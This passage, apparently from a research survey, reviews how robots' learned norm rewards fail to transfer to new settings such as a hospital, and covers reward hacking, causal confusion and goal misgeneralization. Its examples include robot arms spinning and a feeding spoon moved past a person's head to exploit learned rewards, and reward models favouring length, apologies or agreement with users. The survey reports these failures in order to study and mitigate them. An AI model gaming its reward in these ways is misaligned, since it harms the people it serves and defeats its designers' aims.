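The larger of the two experiments by Peschl and colleagues is typical of how researchers test norm rewards in simulation. A grid of 256 squares contains 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases, and the agent has 50 steps. The task reward counts only deliveries. The norms come from two simulated demonstrators, one that helps people and one that cleans tiles. Both avoid stepping on vases. A formula determines which of two episodes is better. The objects start in new random positions in every episode, in both training and testing.

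This design has several advantages. The researchers know the true aims, so they can count how many people the agent helped and how many vases it broke. Because the layouts vary, an agent can't succeed by memorising one. The demonstrators made no deliveries, so the experiment also tests whether the agent still follows the norms when it has to make deliveries as well.

The learned norms transferred in part. With suitable weights on delivery and the norm, agents made a fair number of deliveries and broke no vases, although only the demonstrations had conveyed that vases matter. Agents broke more vases as the weight on delivery rose. The experiment can't show whether flaws in the norm model contributed, because even an agent with a perfect norm model would break vases if the norm had too little weight. Finding out would require checking the score that the learned reward gives to stepping on a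 vase.

Such a test also cannot show what happens outside the generator's range. Every test grid has the same kinds of object under the same dynamics, and none contains anything like a hospital's drip stand. Peschl and colleagues also acknowledge that human feedback is unlikely to be as consistent as their simulated feedback. More worryingly, performance fell when they optimised the learned rewards from scratch, which they take as a sign that the rewards were entangled with the states the original agent had visited. If a reward works less well when an agent retrains on it in the same world, there is little reason to expect it to work in a different one.

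Asking people to compare episodes of the agent's own behaviour may not close the gaps. Peschl and colleagues trained a rival method on 5,000 such comparisons and no demonstrations, and it did not learn to avoid breaking the vases in two of the three settings they tried. They suspect that episodes with few broken vases seldom came up for comparison, which would mean that this data has coverage gaps too.

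### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should not take its reward literally. A designer writes a reward with certain environments in mind, so the written reward is evidence of what she wants in those environments and weak evidence about any others. They model the designer as follows:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

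V is the true reward a robot would earn in the *training* environment by following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot a range of plausible true rewards. If two candidates differ only on terrain that the training environment lacks, V is the same for both, so the written reward gives no grounds for preferring either.

Lavaland is a simulated world with a target to reach, dirt to drive on and grass to avoid. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map includes 5% lava, which the designer never thought of. The robot samples plausible reward functions and picks the path with the highest worst-case score across them. Some of these functions penalise lava heavily, so the robot drives around it. A robot that follows the written reward literally drives through the lava if that route is shorter.

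In a harder version, the robot has no lava sensor, and each square yields 50 noisy measurements. When the researchers fitted the written reward directly to these measurements, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as before. Both the cautious and the literal robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was likely to label some of the lava as target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference. It reasons from the behaviour that the written reward would produce in training, which now depended on the labels, so it had to find a reward on the raw measurements that matched this behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward was. A norm model that works from verbal descriptions also depends on a first step that labels the scene. If the description of the ward mentions only "people in a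 room", it leaves out whatever was unfamiliar about the scene, and the model can't take that into account when it scores the scene.

The method also applies to rewards learned from behaviour, since one of its approximations turns the written reward into imaginary demonstrations and runs inverse reinforcement learning on them. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) starts from real demonstrations. It estimates the uncertainty in each terrain's reward weight, and the robot avoids terrain where this uncertainty is high.

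Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot of this kind avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose the plausible norm cost of the ward ranges from 0 to 10. In the worst case route B is worth 14 − 10 = 4, so the robot rightly takes route A. Now suppose another short cut, through an empty seminar wing, also earns 14 and disturbs nobody. If the norm model has no data on the wing either, its plausible cost has the same range, so the robot avoids it too and needlessly gives up 4 points on every trip.

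If a share *p* of unfamiliar short cuts resembles the ward, a robot that trusts its learned costs earns 14 − 8*p* on average, while a robot that refuses every unfamiliar short cut earns 10. Refusing is therefore better only if *p* is more than a half. As with inferred constraints, the demonstrations hint at *p* only if people had errands that the short cuts would have suited.

Worst-case planning also needs a zero point, because only differences between rewards matter. If the starting position counts as zero under every candidate reward, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If average behaviour in training counts as zero, the robot tries to do what it would have done in training. The second choice worked best in Lavaland, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the training and test maps. In the hospital, the same choice would make the robot default to office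 manners.

### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the proxy reward but charge the agent for departing from the base policy. The agent maximises

J(proxy) − λ · √χ²

where J(proxy) is its average proxy reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. χ² compares how often the agent and the base policy visit each state and take each action there. It is the sum of (agent's share of time)² / (base policy's share of time), minus 1. If the agent spends 10% of its time in a situation where the base policy spends 1%, that situation contributes 0.1² / 0.01 = 1 to the sum. If the base policy spends only 0.1% of its time there, the contribution is 10, and if it never goes there, the penalty is infinite.

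Their results show what this caution costs. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

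The penalty prevented reward hacking in all three simulators. In traffic control and insulin dosing, the agent achieved about 85% of the improvement over the base policy possible with the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, where the proxy leaves out the political damage from restrictions, it achieved only 11%. These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a robot's owner could not do.

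Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the agent against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In states the base policy never visits, the correlation doesn't constrain the reward, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad and the agent has to avoid those states. Agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method sometimes still entered them, because the network that estimates how unusual a situation is had not trained for long enough. Longer training made these visits much rarer.

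The new method raised worst-case reward while keeping true reward competitive. To make it less conservative, Liu and colleagues also tried a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from training, such as a drip stand that a robot has never encountered.

Both methods are hard to apply to a mobile robot because they need a base policy that already behaves acceptably where the robot will work. A penalty computed from office recordings would count every encounter with a hospital bed as a departure from normal behaviour. The owner would have to record hospital staff instead, and could then use those recordings to relearn the norms.

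### Discounting doubtful scores

Another approach leaves the agent free to go anywhere but lowers individual scores that look unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tests this on a language model that writes up to 512 answers to a problem and submits the one a reward model scores highest. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% as the number of answers grew, then fell to 71.5% at 512, because a bigger pool contains more wrong answers that happen to score well. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from each answer's score. This raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1%.

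They then tested the same network, trained only on grade-school mathematics, on much harder problems outside mathematics. The reward model alone picked a correct answer 1.7% of the time, and adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and submitting the most typical answer gave 22.1%, so using the reward model this far from its training data made the results worse.

Typical answers are a sensible fallback for such problems, partly because they tend to follow the required format. A norm model's equivalent would be to prefer familiar conduct, such as passing at normal walking speed, which may be wrong beside a patient who is just out of surgery.

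*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty, which it measures by combining disagreement among five value estimates with disagreement among three simulated annotators. In a small grid, one square gave the agent 4 points but was truly harmful, and the real goal gave 10. Visits to the harmful square fell from about 16 per episode to nearly none. The true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, but the agent took about 400 of its 500 episodes to settle on the real goal.

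Singha's annotators disagreed about the harmful square by design, so the uncertainty there was bound to be high. Real raters who had never seen a ward might all agree on the same wrong answer, which would make the uncertainty low. Dividing the reward by the uncertainty is also wrong for norms, because a norm reward consists largely of penalties. Dividing a penalty of −8 by 4 gives −2, so higher uncertainty about a violation makes the penalty milder. Subtracting the uncertainty, as Yu and colleagues do, avoids this.

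### Asking people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected asking the designer further questions to matter more than planning cautiously. In the hospital example, suppose asking a nurse about an unfamiliar short cut loses the robot 1 point for the delay. The robot then takes the short cut when it is harmless and route A when it isn't, and earns 13 − 4*p* points on average. Asking beats refusing every short cut if *p* is below three quarters, and beats trusting the learned costs if *p* is above one quarter.

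The advantage grows if the robot can reuse the answers. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) analyses an agent in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but consults a mentor in unfamiliar situations. The paper proves that both the agent's average shortfall from the best policy and the share of steps on which it has to ask shrink to zero. In the hospital, the penalty for asking would then fade away, leaving 14 − 4*p*, which is never worse than trusting or refusing.

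The proof assumes what the paper calls local generalization, roughly that an answer for one situation also holds for similar ones. The situations must be similar in the features the norm depends on. To the robot's sensors, a ward at night may look much like an office after hours, with dim lights and nobody moving. The robot would then detect nothing unfamiliar and go in without asking.

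## Controlled tests of misleading cues in learned norm models

A norm model can also fail in situations that look ordinary. Suppose the office staff never walk in on people who need quiet. In that office, a closed door always means somebody is working inside, and empty rooms are left open. A model trained on the staff's behaviour could learn to avoid rooms where people need quiet, or to avoid rooms with closed doors. In the hospital, nurses leave the ward doors open at night so they can hear the patients, and keep the empty storerooms shut.

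| Room | Door | Someone needs quiet | May the robot enter? | Verdict of a model that relies on the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, meeting in progress | Closed | Yes | No | No |
| Office, someone on the phone | Closed | Yes | No | No |
| Office, empty meeting room | Open | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital, ward at night | Open | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hospital, empty storeroom | Closed | No | Yes | No |

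The model that relies on the door is right about every office room and wrong about both hospital rooms. The usual test, which measures accuracy on data held out from training, would miss these errors because the held-out rooms are also office rooms, where closed doors and the need for quiet always go together. The door is a spurious correlate, meaning it accompanies good conduct in the training data but does not make the conduct good. Researchers call reliance on such a feature causal confusion.

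As with the two-door corridor, more recordings from the same office would not help. Even if one office room in a hundred breaks the pattern, the model that relies on the door still scores 99% on held-out data.

### High test accuracy, bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how far a reward model's test accuracy can diverge from the quality of the behaviour it produces. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with a jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used a formula, the true reward, to determine which of two recorded episodes was better, and trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

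| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Arm speed was weakly correlated with better performance in the recordings, and spinning moved the arm faster than any recording did. In the feeding task, nearly every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward moving the spoon further towards the head instead of closer to the mouth. The robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The learned reward gave this behaviour a score of 277, compared with 124 for the robot that fed people properly, so the error was in the reward and not in the robot's training.

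Training on the learned reward took the robots to states where the correlation no longer held, even though the environment had not changed. Moving robots to a hospital can break a correlation before any retraining starts.

Tien and colleagues also looked for what makes the problem worse. Removing features irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help on the feeding task, because the model needed the feature that misled it, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Doors are a similar case, since a robot has to notice them to knock.

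A feeding robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4% when its reward model had no information about where the food went. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the robot could do the task without the missing information, but the reward model needed it to learn the reward. This is worrying for norm models, which usually have no input for what people expect of one another.

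More data had mixed effects. In the feeding task, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3%. In the reaching task, more data raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the robot's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for leaving the training data. This made performance worse because the robot exploited the learned penalty as well, though Laidlaw and colleagues later succeeded with a similar approach.

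In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a misleading cue. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for some tasks and always blue for others, and in the test they swapped the colours. For a reward model that learned a single task from camera images, accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3% on pulling and from 83.3% to 16.7% on picking up. Both scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that the model was following colour. When the model received numerical measurements instead of images, accuracy on pulling fell only to 86.7%. A perfect correlation therefore makes this failure possible but not inevitable, and much depends on which feature is easier to learn.

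The researchers in both studies knew the true reward, so they could tell why a model failed. But they also chose the tasks and the data, and Hwang and colleagues deliberately made the correlation perfect. The results show that models can fail by picking up misleading cues, but the failure rates don't measure how often models of real norms do this.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.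 They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its reward specifies.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to find lines or yellow objects, and the training reward was consistent with both goals.

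Tien and colleagues' robots behaved badly but scored well on their learned reward, whereas the CoinRun agent's bad behaviour scored badly because its reward was correctly tied to the coin in every level. The hospital robot's owner can tell these cases apart as before, by comparing the norm model's scores with the staff's judgements. If only the policy is at fault, retraining it in the hospital on the same norm reward should help. Reward transfer can therefore correct goal misgeneralization, but any causal confusion in the reward transfers too.

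Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a reward model may generalise before a policy does because it has to predict the score of only one action, while a policy has to get a whole sequence of actions right. This simpler task doesn't help the reward model if the sequence is easy and the cue is misleading.

Checking one learned component also doesn't reveal what the others have learned. Although the CoinRun agent was trained with a correct reward, its actions and its critic, a network that estimates future reward, came to reflect two different wrong goals. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went past the spot the critic rated highest and through the wall all 114 times it got there.

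### Cues that nobody planted

Chatbot reward models provide evidence closer to real norms, because they learn from human judgements of answers and nobody inserts the misleading cues on purpose. For example, the answers people prefer tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for misleading cues in RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. In the safety portion, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they occurred. In another portion, nine of the ten most predictive features were properties such as length and formatting rather than wording. In a third portion, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features reliably predicted the label. Because the search covered only the test data, it shows that a reward model could score well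 by responding to apologies, but not that any model does so.

Some cues are hard to remove because they are partly informative. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models that favour answers agreeing with the user. It uses only questions where the model ranked the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. The correction it tested could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss.

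Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 170, as intended. But the model expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the drop.

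They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another cue, even if the testers know the true reward. The difference appears only after a model has trained on the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out such a move, and in five of them true reward fell in at least one setting.

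Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all of these posts, other users had judged the poster at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a penalty on length could favour telling people that their rudeness was fine. In their own training runs, though, the researchers found no significant change in how readily the model gave in to users.

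### Breaking the correlation in training

The most direct fix is to include training cases where the cue and the cause don't coincide. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere. The amount of variation needed differs between tasks. In a maze where the cheese always lay in a small area near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to enlarge that area considerably before the agent stopped relying on location. Hwang and colleagues' reward model also improved when it learned four tasks together, with red marking the larger cube in two and blue in the others. Its accuracy on pulling after the colour swap rose from 5.3% to 58.7%, still little better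 than guessing.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in a thousand, and the score in each maze runs from 0 to 1. An agent that always heads for the corner falls at most 0.001 short of the best average score, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best can produce this agent.

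Their alternative uses an adversary, a program that keeps choosing the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese therefore faces more and more mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. They prove that if training brings the worst shortfall within ε of the lowest achievable, the agent also comes within ε of the best average score on any mix of mazes the adversary could have chosen. This holds when the agent can observe the whole maze. In experiments, training with existing methods of this kind was more robust than training on random mazes, but some agents still learned the wrong goal.

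The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare cases, which is uncertain for a learned norm reward. If the norm model relies on doors, a robot that enters the open ward loses no reward, so choosing wards does not help the adversary. The method can protect a policy from a misleading cue, but someone still has to supply correct judgements about the wards.

Counterfactual pairs, which differ in one respect, supply such judgements. In the door example, people would compare entering the same room with and without a sleeping patient, and would mark entering an empty room as equally acceptable whether its door is open or shut. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to text. A language model lists what makes an answer good, such as being factual, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one respect. The researchers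 also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie, which trains the reward model not to favour polish when the content is irrelevant.

With one base model, accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%, and on its safety questions from 77.5% to 87.1%. But rewording and added irrelevant text still cut the model's ranking accuracy by 19.8%, only slightly less than the 21.5% lost by the strongest competing model. With another base model, it scored about three points below that competitor on difficult chat questions. The method needs no list of misleading cues, which is an advantage because, as *DynaCF* (2026) notes, many corrections work only on cues named beforehand. It does need a language model that can identify what matters, and for a norm in an unfamiliar hospital, identifying this may be as hard as the original problem.

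### Looking for what stays constant

Invariant reward learning looks for features that predict good conduct in the same way across several sources of data. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) keep each demonstrator's recordings separate and penalise a reward if adjusting it would improve its fit to some demonstrators. They then changed the body mass of simulated robots and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The penalty improved true performance in three of five environments and did not reduce it in the other two. They chose the penalty's strength separately for each environment, so the gains might be smaller if it had to be fixed in advance.

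This method can only discard cues that vary between sources. If every demonstrator works in the same office, the door predicts good conduct for all of them, so the method keeps it as a cue. Ovinnikov and colleagues also treat differences between demonstrators as individual preferences around a shared goal. But if nurses knock and visitors don't, that difference may itself be part of the norm, and a method that keeps only what all demonstrators have in common would discard it.

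Hwang and colleagues instead attach a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model converts the sentence into a direction in the space where the reward model represents episodes, and training pushes the reward model to base the preference on differences along that direction. With images and four tasks, the best version scored at least 96% on every task after the colour swap. Reasons still helped when only a quarter of the comparisons had them. In the version with numerical measurements, they raised accuracy on the picking-up task from 54.0% to 78.3%. The gains were smaller on a task not used in training, where accuracy rose from 54.7% to 66.3%. The researchers generated all the reasons automatically from the true reward, whereas people may give vague or mistaken ones.

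### Keeping several explanations open

A learner could also keep both explanations, the door and the need for quiet, until it has to choose. Both fit the office data, but they imply different behavior at the ward's open door. The robot can stop there and ask a nurse, and a single answer rules out one of them. This works even though an open door is familiar, because the robot asks when the explanations conflict, not when a situation is new.

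Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built a small benchmark of misleading correlations and reduced the confusion by choosing which comparisons to show people. Their method uses the reward model's uncertainty and assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that shares its name with the game, reports that an agent learned to go for the coin after training with it always on the right. The agent did so by continuing to learn, without any reward information, in levels with the coin elsewhere.

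Disagreement between explanations is useful only if one of them is right, or at least differs from the others where it matters. Suppose cleaners have just disinfected an empty hospital room and left its door open to air it. The door is open and nobody inside needs quiet, so the robot may enter under both explanations, and it does so without asking.

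## Norms written as logical rules

The written rule "do not enter a room that cleaners are airing" would have kept the robot out of the freshly disinfected room. It refers only to a kind of room and what is happening in it, not to doors or other features of the office, so an explicit rule like this may transfer where a learned number does not. For example, "do not enter a private room" still holds when the rooms in the two-door corridor swap places, unlike the reward for turning left, provided the robot can tell which room is private.

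Much of this advantage comes from the vocabulary the rules use. A designer could define a numerical reward on the same facts, such as −1 for being in a private room, and it would transfer just as well. But people can read and correct a rule, which is hard to do with a neural network. A rule can also refer to the order of events, which a norm reward of the form R_norm(s, a) can do only if the state records what has already happened.

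### Obligations and order in time

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses O(p | q) to mean that p is obligatory when q holds, F(p | q) that p is forbidden, and P(p | q) that p is explicitly permitted. F(p | q) is the same as O(¬p | q), where ¬ means "not". An explicit permission is an exception that overrides a prohibition. The paper also uses definitions, such as "turning right counts as proceeding", to link concrete acts to the more abstract terms in a rule.

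Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes sequences of events. Its building blocks are propositions, which are true or false at each step. G φ means that φ holds now and at every later step, and φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does. The office norm of letting people out of the lift first then becomes

G(lift_opens → (¬enter U doorway_clear))

A norm for a robot using a lift can be written as a logical formula that does not depend on the building: at every step, if the lift opens, the robot stays out until the doorway is clear. If nobody is getting out, the doorway is already clear and the robot may go in at once.

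The formula also contains a subtle error. U requires the doorway to clear eventually, so if the lift breaks down with a trolley stuck in the door, the robot violates the formula even if it stands still. A weaker version of "until" avoids this problem. LTL also describes only what happens, so saying that the robot *ought* to behave this way requires deontic logic.

### Learning a rule from behaviour

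Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, infer linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas, rather than rewards, from demonstrations. They prefer short formulas with a low violation cost. This cost is the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted from a recording for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. The cost must be lower for the demonstrator than for an agent acting at random, so a formula that is true of all behaviour earns no credit. A genetic algorithm searches for good formulas by recombining and altering a population of 100 over 50 generations.

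In Kasenberg and Scheutz's simplest test, an agent keeps trying to reach a good state and succeeds 1% of the time. The true rule is "always be in the good state". When they scored formulas by the states the agent reached, the search found this rule in only 2 of 20 runs and otherwise returned a formula that nothing can satisfy. When they scored formulas by the actions the agent chose, the search found the rule in all 20 runs.

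The other test used a vacuum-cleaning robot whose true rule was to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The search never recovered this rule. Every run returned "the room is always clean" and "the room will always be clean at some later point", which are shorter and, as with the ambiguity in the two-door corridor, lead to the same behaviour. In a building where mopping is quicker, a robot with a learned rule would mop instead of vacuuming as the true rule requires. The learned rules are at least short enough for a person to notice the difference.

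Each run of the vacuum test took about nine hours for an environment with 77 states, and Kasenberg and Scheutz did not test the learned formulas in any other environment. They suggested that a learner could propose new environments and ask for demonstrations in them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes a related approach, using queries to distinguish between candidate formulas.

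### Rules as rewards and as filters

A reward machine turns a rule into a reward by tracking stages. For the lift norm, the machine moves from "idle" to "waiting" when the lift opens and back to "idle" when the doorway clears. If the robot enters during "waiting", it loses a point. Adding the current stage to the robot's state lets ordinary reinforcement learning handle a norm that depends on past events. The same machine can be used in the hospital, but the robot generally has to learn a new policy there. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) notes that most methods that derive rewards from temporal logic learn a single fixed task.

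*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, introduced a supervisor that checks an agent's options while the agent acts. The supervisor passes facts about the current state and a set of norms to a theorem prover, then removes any action the norms forbid. If every action breaks some norm, it recommends those that violate the norms least.

Neufeld later used the supervisor's verdicts as training penalties too. The test was a small version of Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player earns 200 points for eating a blue ghost. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent. They defined eating a blue ghost as eating a person, and eating a person as not benevolent.

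| Norm penalties in training | Supervisor active in test | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The supervisor prevented every violation on its own, but an agent that had not trained with the norms won far fewer games under its supervision. Similarly, a delivery robot trained in an office and then given new hospital rules might obey them but deliver very little until it retrains.

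The norms were easy to change. When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the trained agents went back to eating an average of 0.851 ghosts per game. For a larger maze with a second, orange ghost, Neufeld only had to add a line stating that eating the orange ghost also counts as eating a person. A learned reward might have needed new examples, but somebody still had to notice that the line was missing.

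### Policies that accept unfamiliar formulas

An agent can also take the formula as an input, so that a new rule doesn't require retraining. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained one policy on randomly generated formulas in a grid of 49 squares, 24 of them marked with letters. After each step, their system rewrites the formula to include only what the agent still has to do. For example, "go to A and then to B" becomes "go to B" once the agent has reached A.

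They then tested formulas larger than any in training. The score is the share of episodes in which the agent satisfied the formula minus the share in which the agent violated it. On tasks with letters to avoid, their best agent scored 0.97 on formulas like those in training and 0.99 on sequences up to twice as long. Its score fell to 0.64 when it had to satisfy three sets of requirements at once, compared with at most two in training. An agent that read the formula without the rewriting step scored 0.32, −0.03 and −0.35 on the same tests. The weak result on simultaneous requirements matters because a corridor robot has to follow several norms at once.

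*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) converts each formula into an automaton, a diagram of the stages the agent can go through to satisfy it. It then extracts sequences of conditions to reach and conditions to avoid. A single policy learns to follow random sequences of this kind, and for a new formula the system picks the sequence with the highest estimated value. On 16 complex formulas in three simulated environments, success rates ranged from 86% to 100%, compared with 7% to 100% for LTL2Action. The agent also considers what it must avoid when choosing between goals, so it can head for the safer one. The method also handles tasks that never end, which suit norms better than tasks that finish.

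These tests changed the formulas and the positions of objects, but not the meanings of the propositions. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) describes a policy that learns to achieve conditions *a* and *b* separately and can then achieve both together. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) describes an agent that can also handle new propositions, provided that it observes them in the same way as those in training. The paper calls transfer without retraining an open challenge when the new propositions involve a different kind of observation, such as the agent's speed or heading. A robot trained only on rules about places would face this problem with a hospital rule about driving slowly past beds.

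### One set of norms in a shop and a factory

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, moved a set of abstract norms between two settings. The norms refer to roles, actions and things. They require a buyer to get the goods, to pay at the paying place, and to get the goods before paying. A separate list, the grounding, connects these terms to a particular place. In a simulated shop, the buyer was a robot called Robby and the goods were a pack of batteries.

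The policy received detailed information only about whatever the grounding picked out, which cut its input from 162 numbers to 39. When Tomic and colleagues changed the goods from batteries to a drill, Robby fetched and paid for the drill without retraining. They then gave the policy to Forky, a slower robot in a larger factory yard. Forky was the buyer, a box on a conveyor belt counted as the goods, and leaving the box at a disposal hatch counted as paying.

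With the copied policy, Forky reached the hatch in "most of the episodes", though Tomic and colleagues give no success rate. A robot trained from scratch in the yard on the same norms achieved nothing significant in 4 million steps. This result reverses the usual argument for transferring rewards instead of policies, because the norm reward was correct in the yard but only the robot with the copied policy could earn it.

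The experiment is weaker evidence about social norms. Taking a box to a hatch resembles paying only in that a robot picks something up and carries it somewhere. The researchers judged the resemblance close enough and wrote the grounding by hand, so the robot did not have to work out whether the norm applied in the new setting, which is often the difficult question.

### Connecting symbols to sensors

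Every method so far needs a way to determine which propositions are true. Vaezipoor and colleagues assume that the detectors make no errors. The lift rule needs a detector for "doorway_clear". A detector trained in the office might recognise only people on their feet, and so report a clear doorway while a porter is pushing a bed out. The robot would then block the bed, but its records would show no violation of the formula.

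The gaps in coverage and misleading cues that affect norm rewards can also affect detectors. Separating the rules from the detectors still helps, because it is easier to check whether a doorway is clear than whether a robot is being polite, and the robot's owner can test the detector on its own. It helps less with a term such as "person waiting", because whether a visitor sitting beside the lift is waiting for it or just resting depends on the visitor's intentions.

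*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measured how much imperfect perception reduces a robot's compliance with rules. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, and the centre cell is off limits unless a sign turns green. The robot uses a learned model to predict where each push will leave the cube, and discards pushes that would break a rule. It obeyed the rules in 64.7% of 400 episodes, about six times as often as a robot that ignored them. When it used the cube's true position instead of predictions, it obeyed them 93% of the time.

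Predictions were off by 3.1 centimetres on average, in cells 13.3 centimetres wide, but for about one push in a hundred the error was 19 centimetres or more. Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised obedience to 88.7%. The system logs every rule it applied and the facts it relied on, so its designers can tell perception errors from reasoning errors.

Even with perfect sensors, a rule needs an exact meaning. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same episodes under several readings of "the cube must not be in the centre cell". The robot obeyed in 65.5% of episodes if any part of the cube counts at any moment, but in 97.8% if only the cube's midpoint counts, and only while the cube is at rest. In the hospital, someone would have to decide whether the robot has entered a ward when its front wheels cross the threshold. Waldner and colleagues recommend publishing each rule with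 the measurement its drafters intended.

### Exceptions and conflicts

Suppose a rule forbids a robot from overtaking people in corridors, but the robot is carrying an emergency drug. In defeasible logic, stronger rules can overturn conclusions drawn from weaker ones. The designers write the prohibition as F(overtake | person_ahead) and the permission as P(overtake | emergency_drug), and specify that the permission takes priority.

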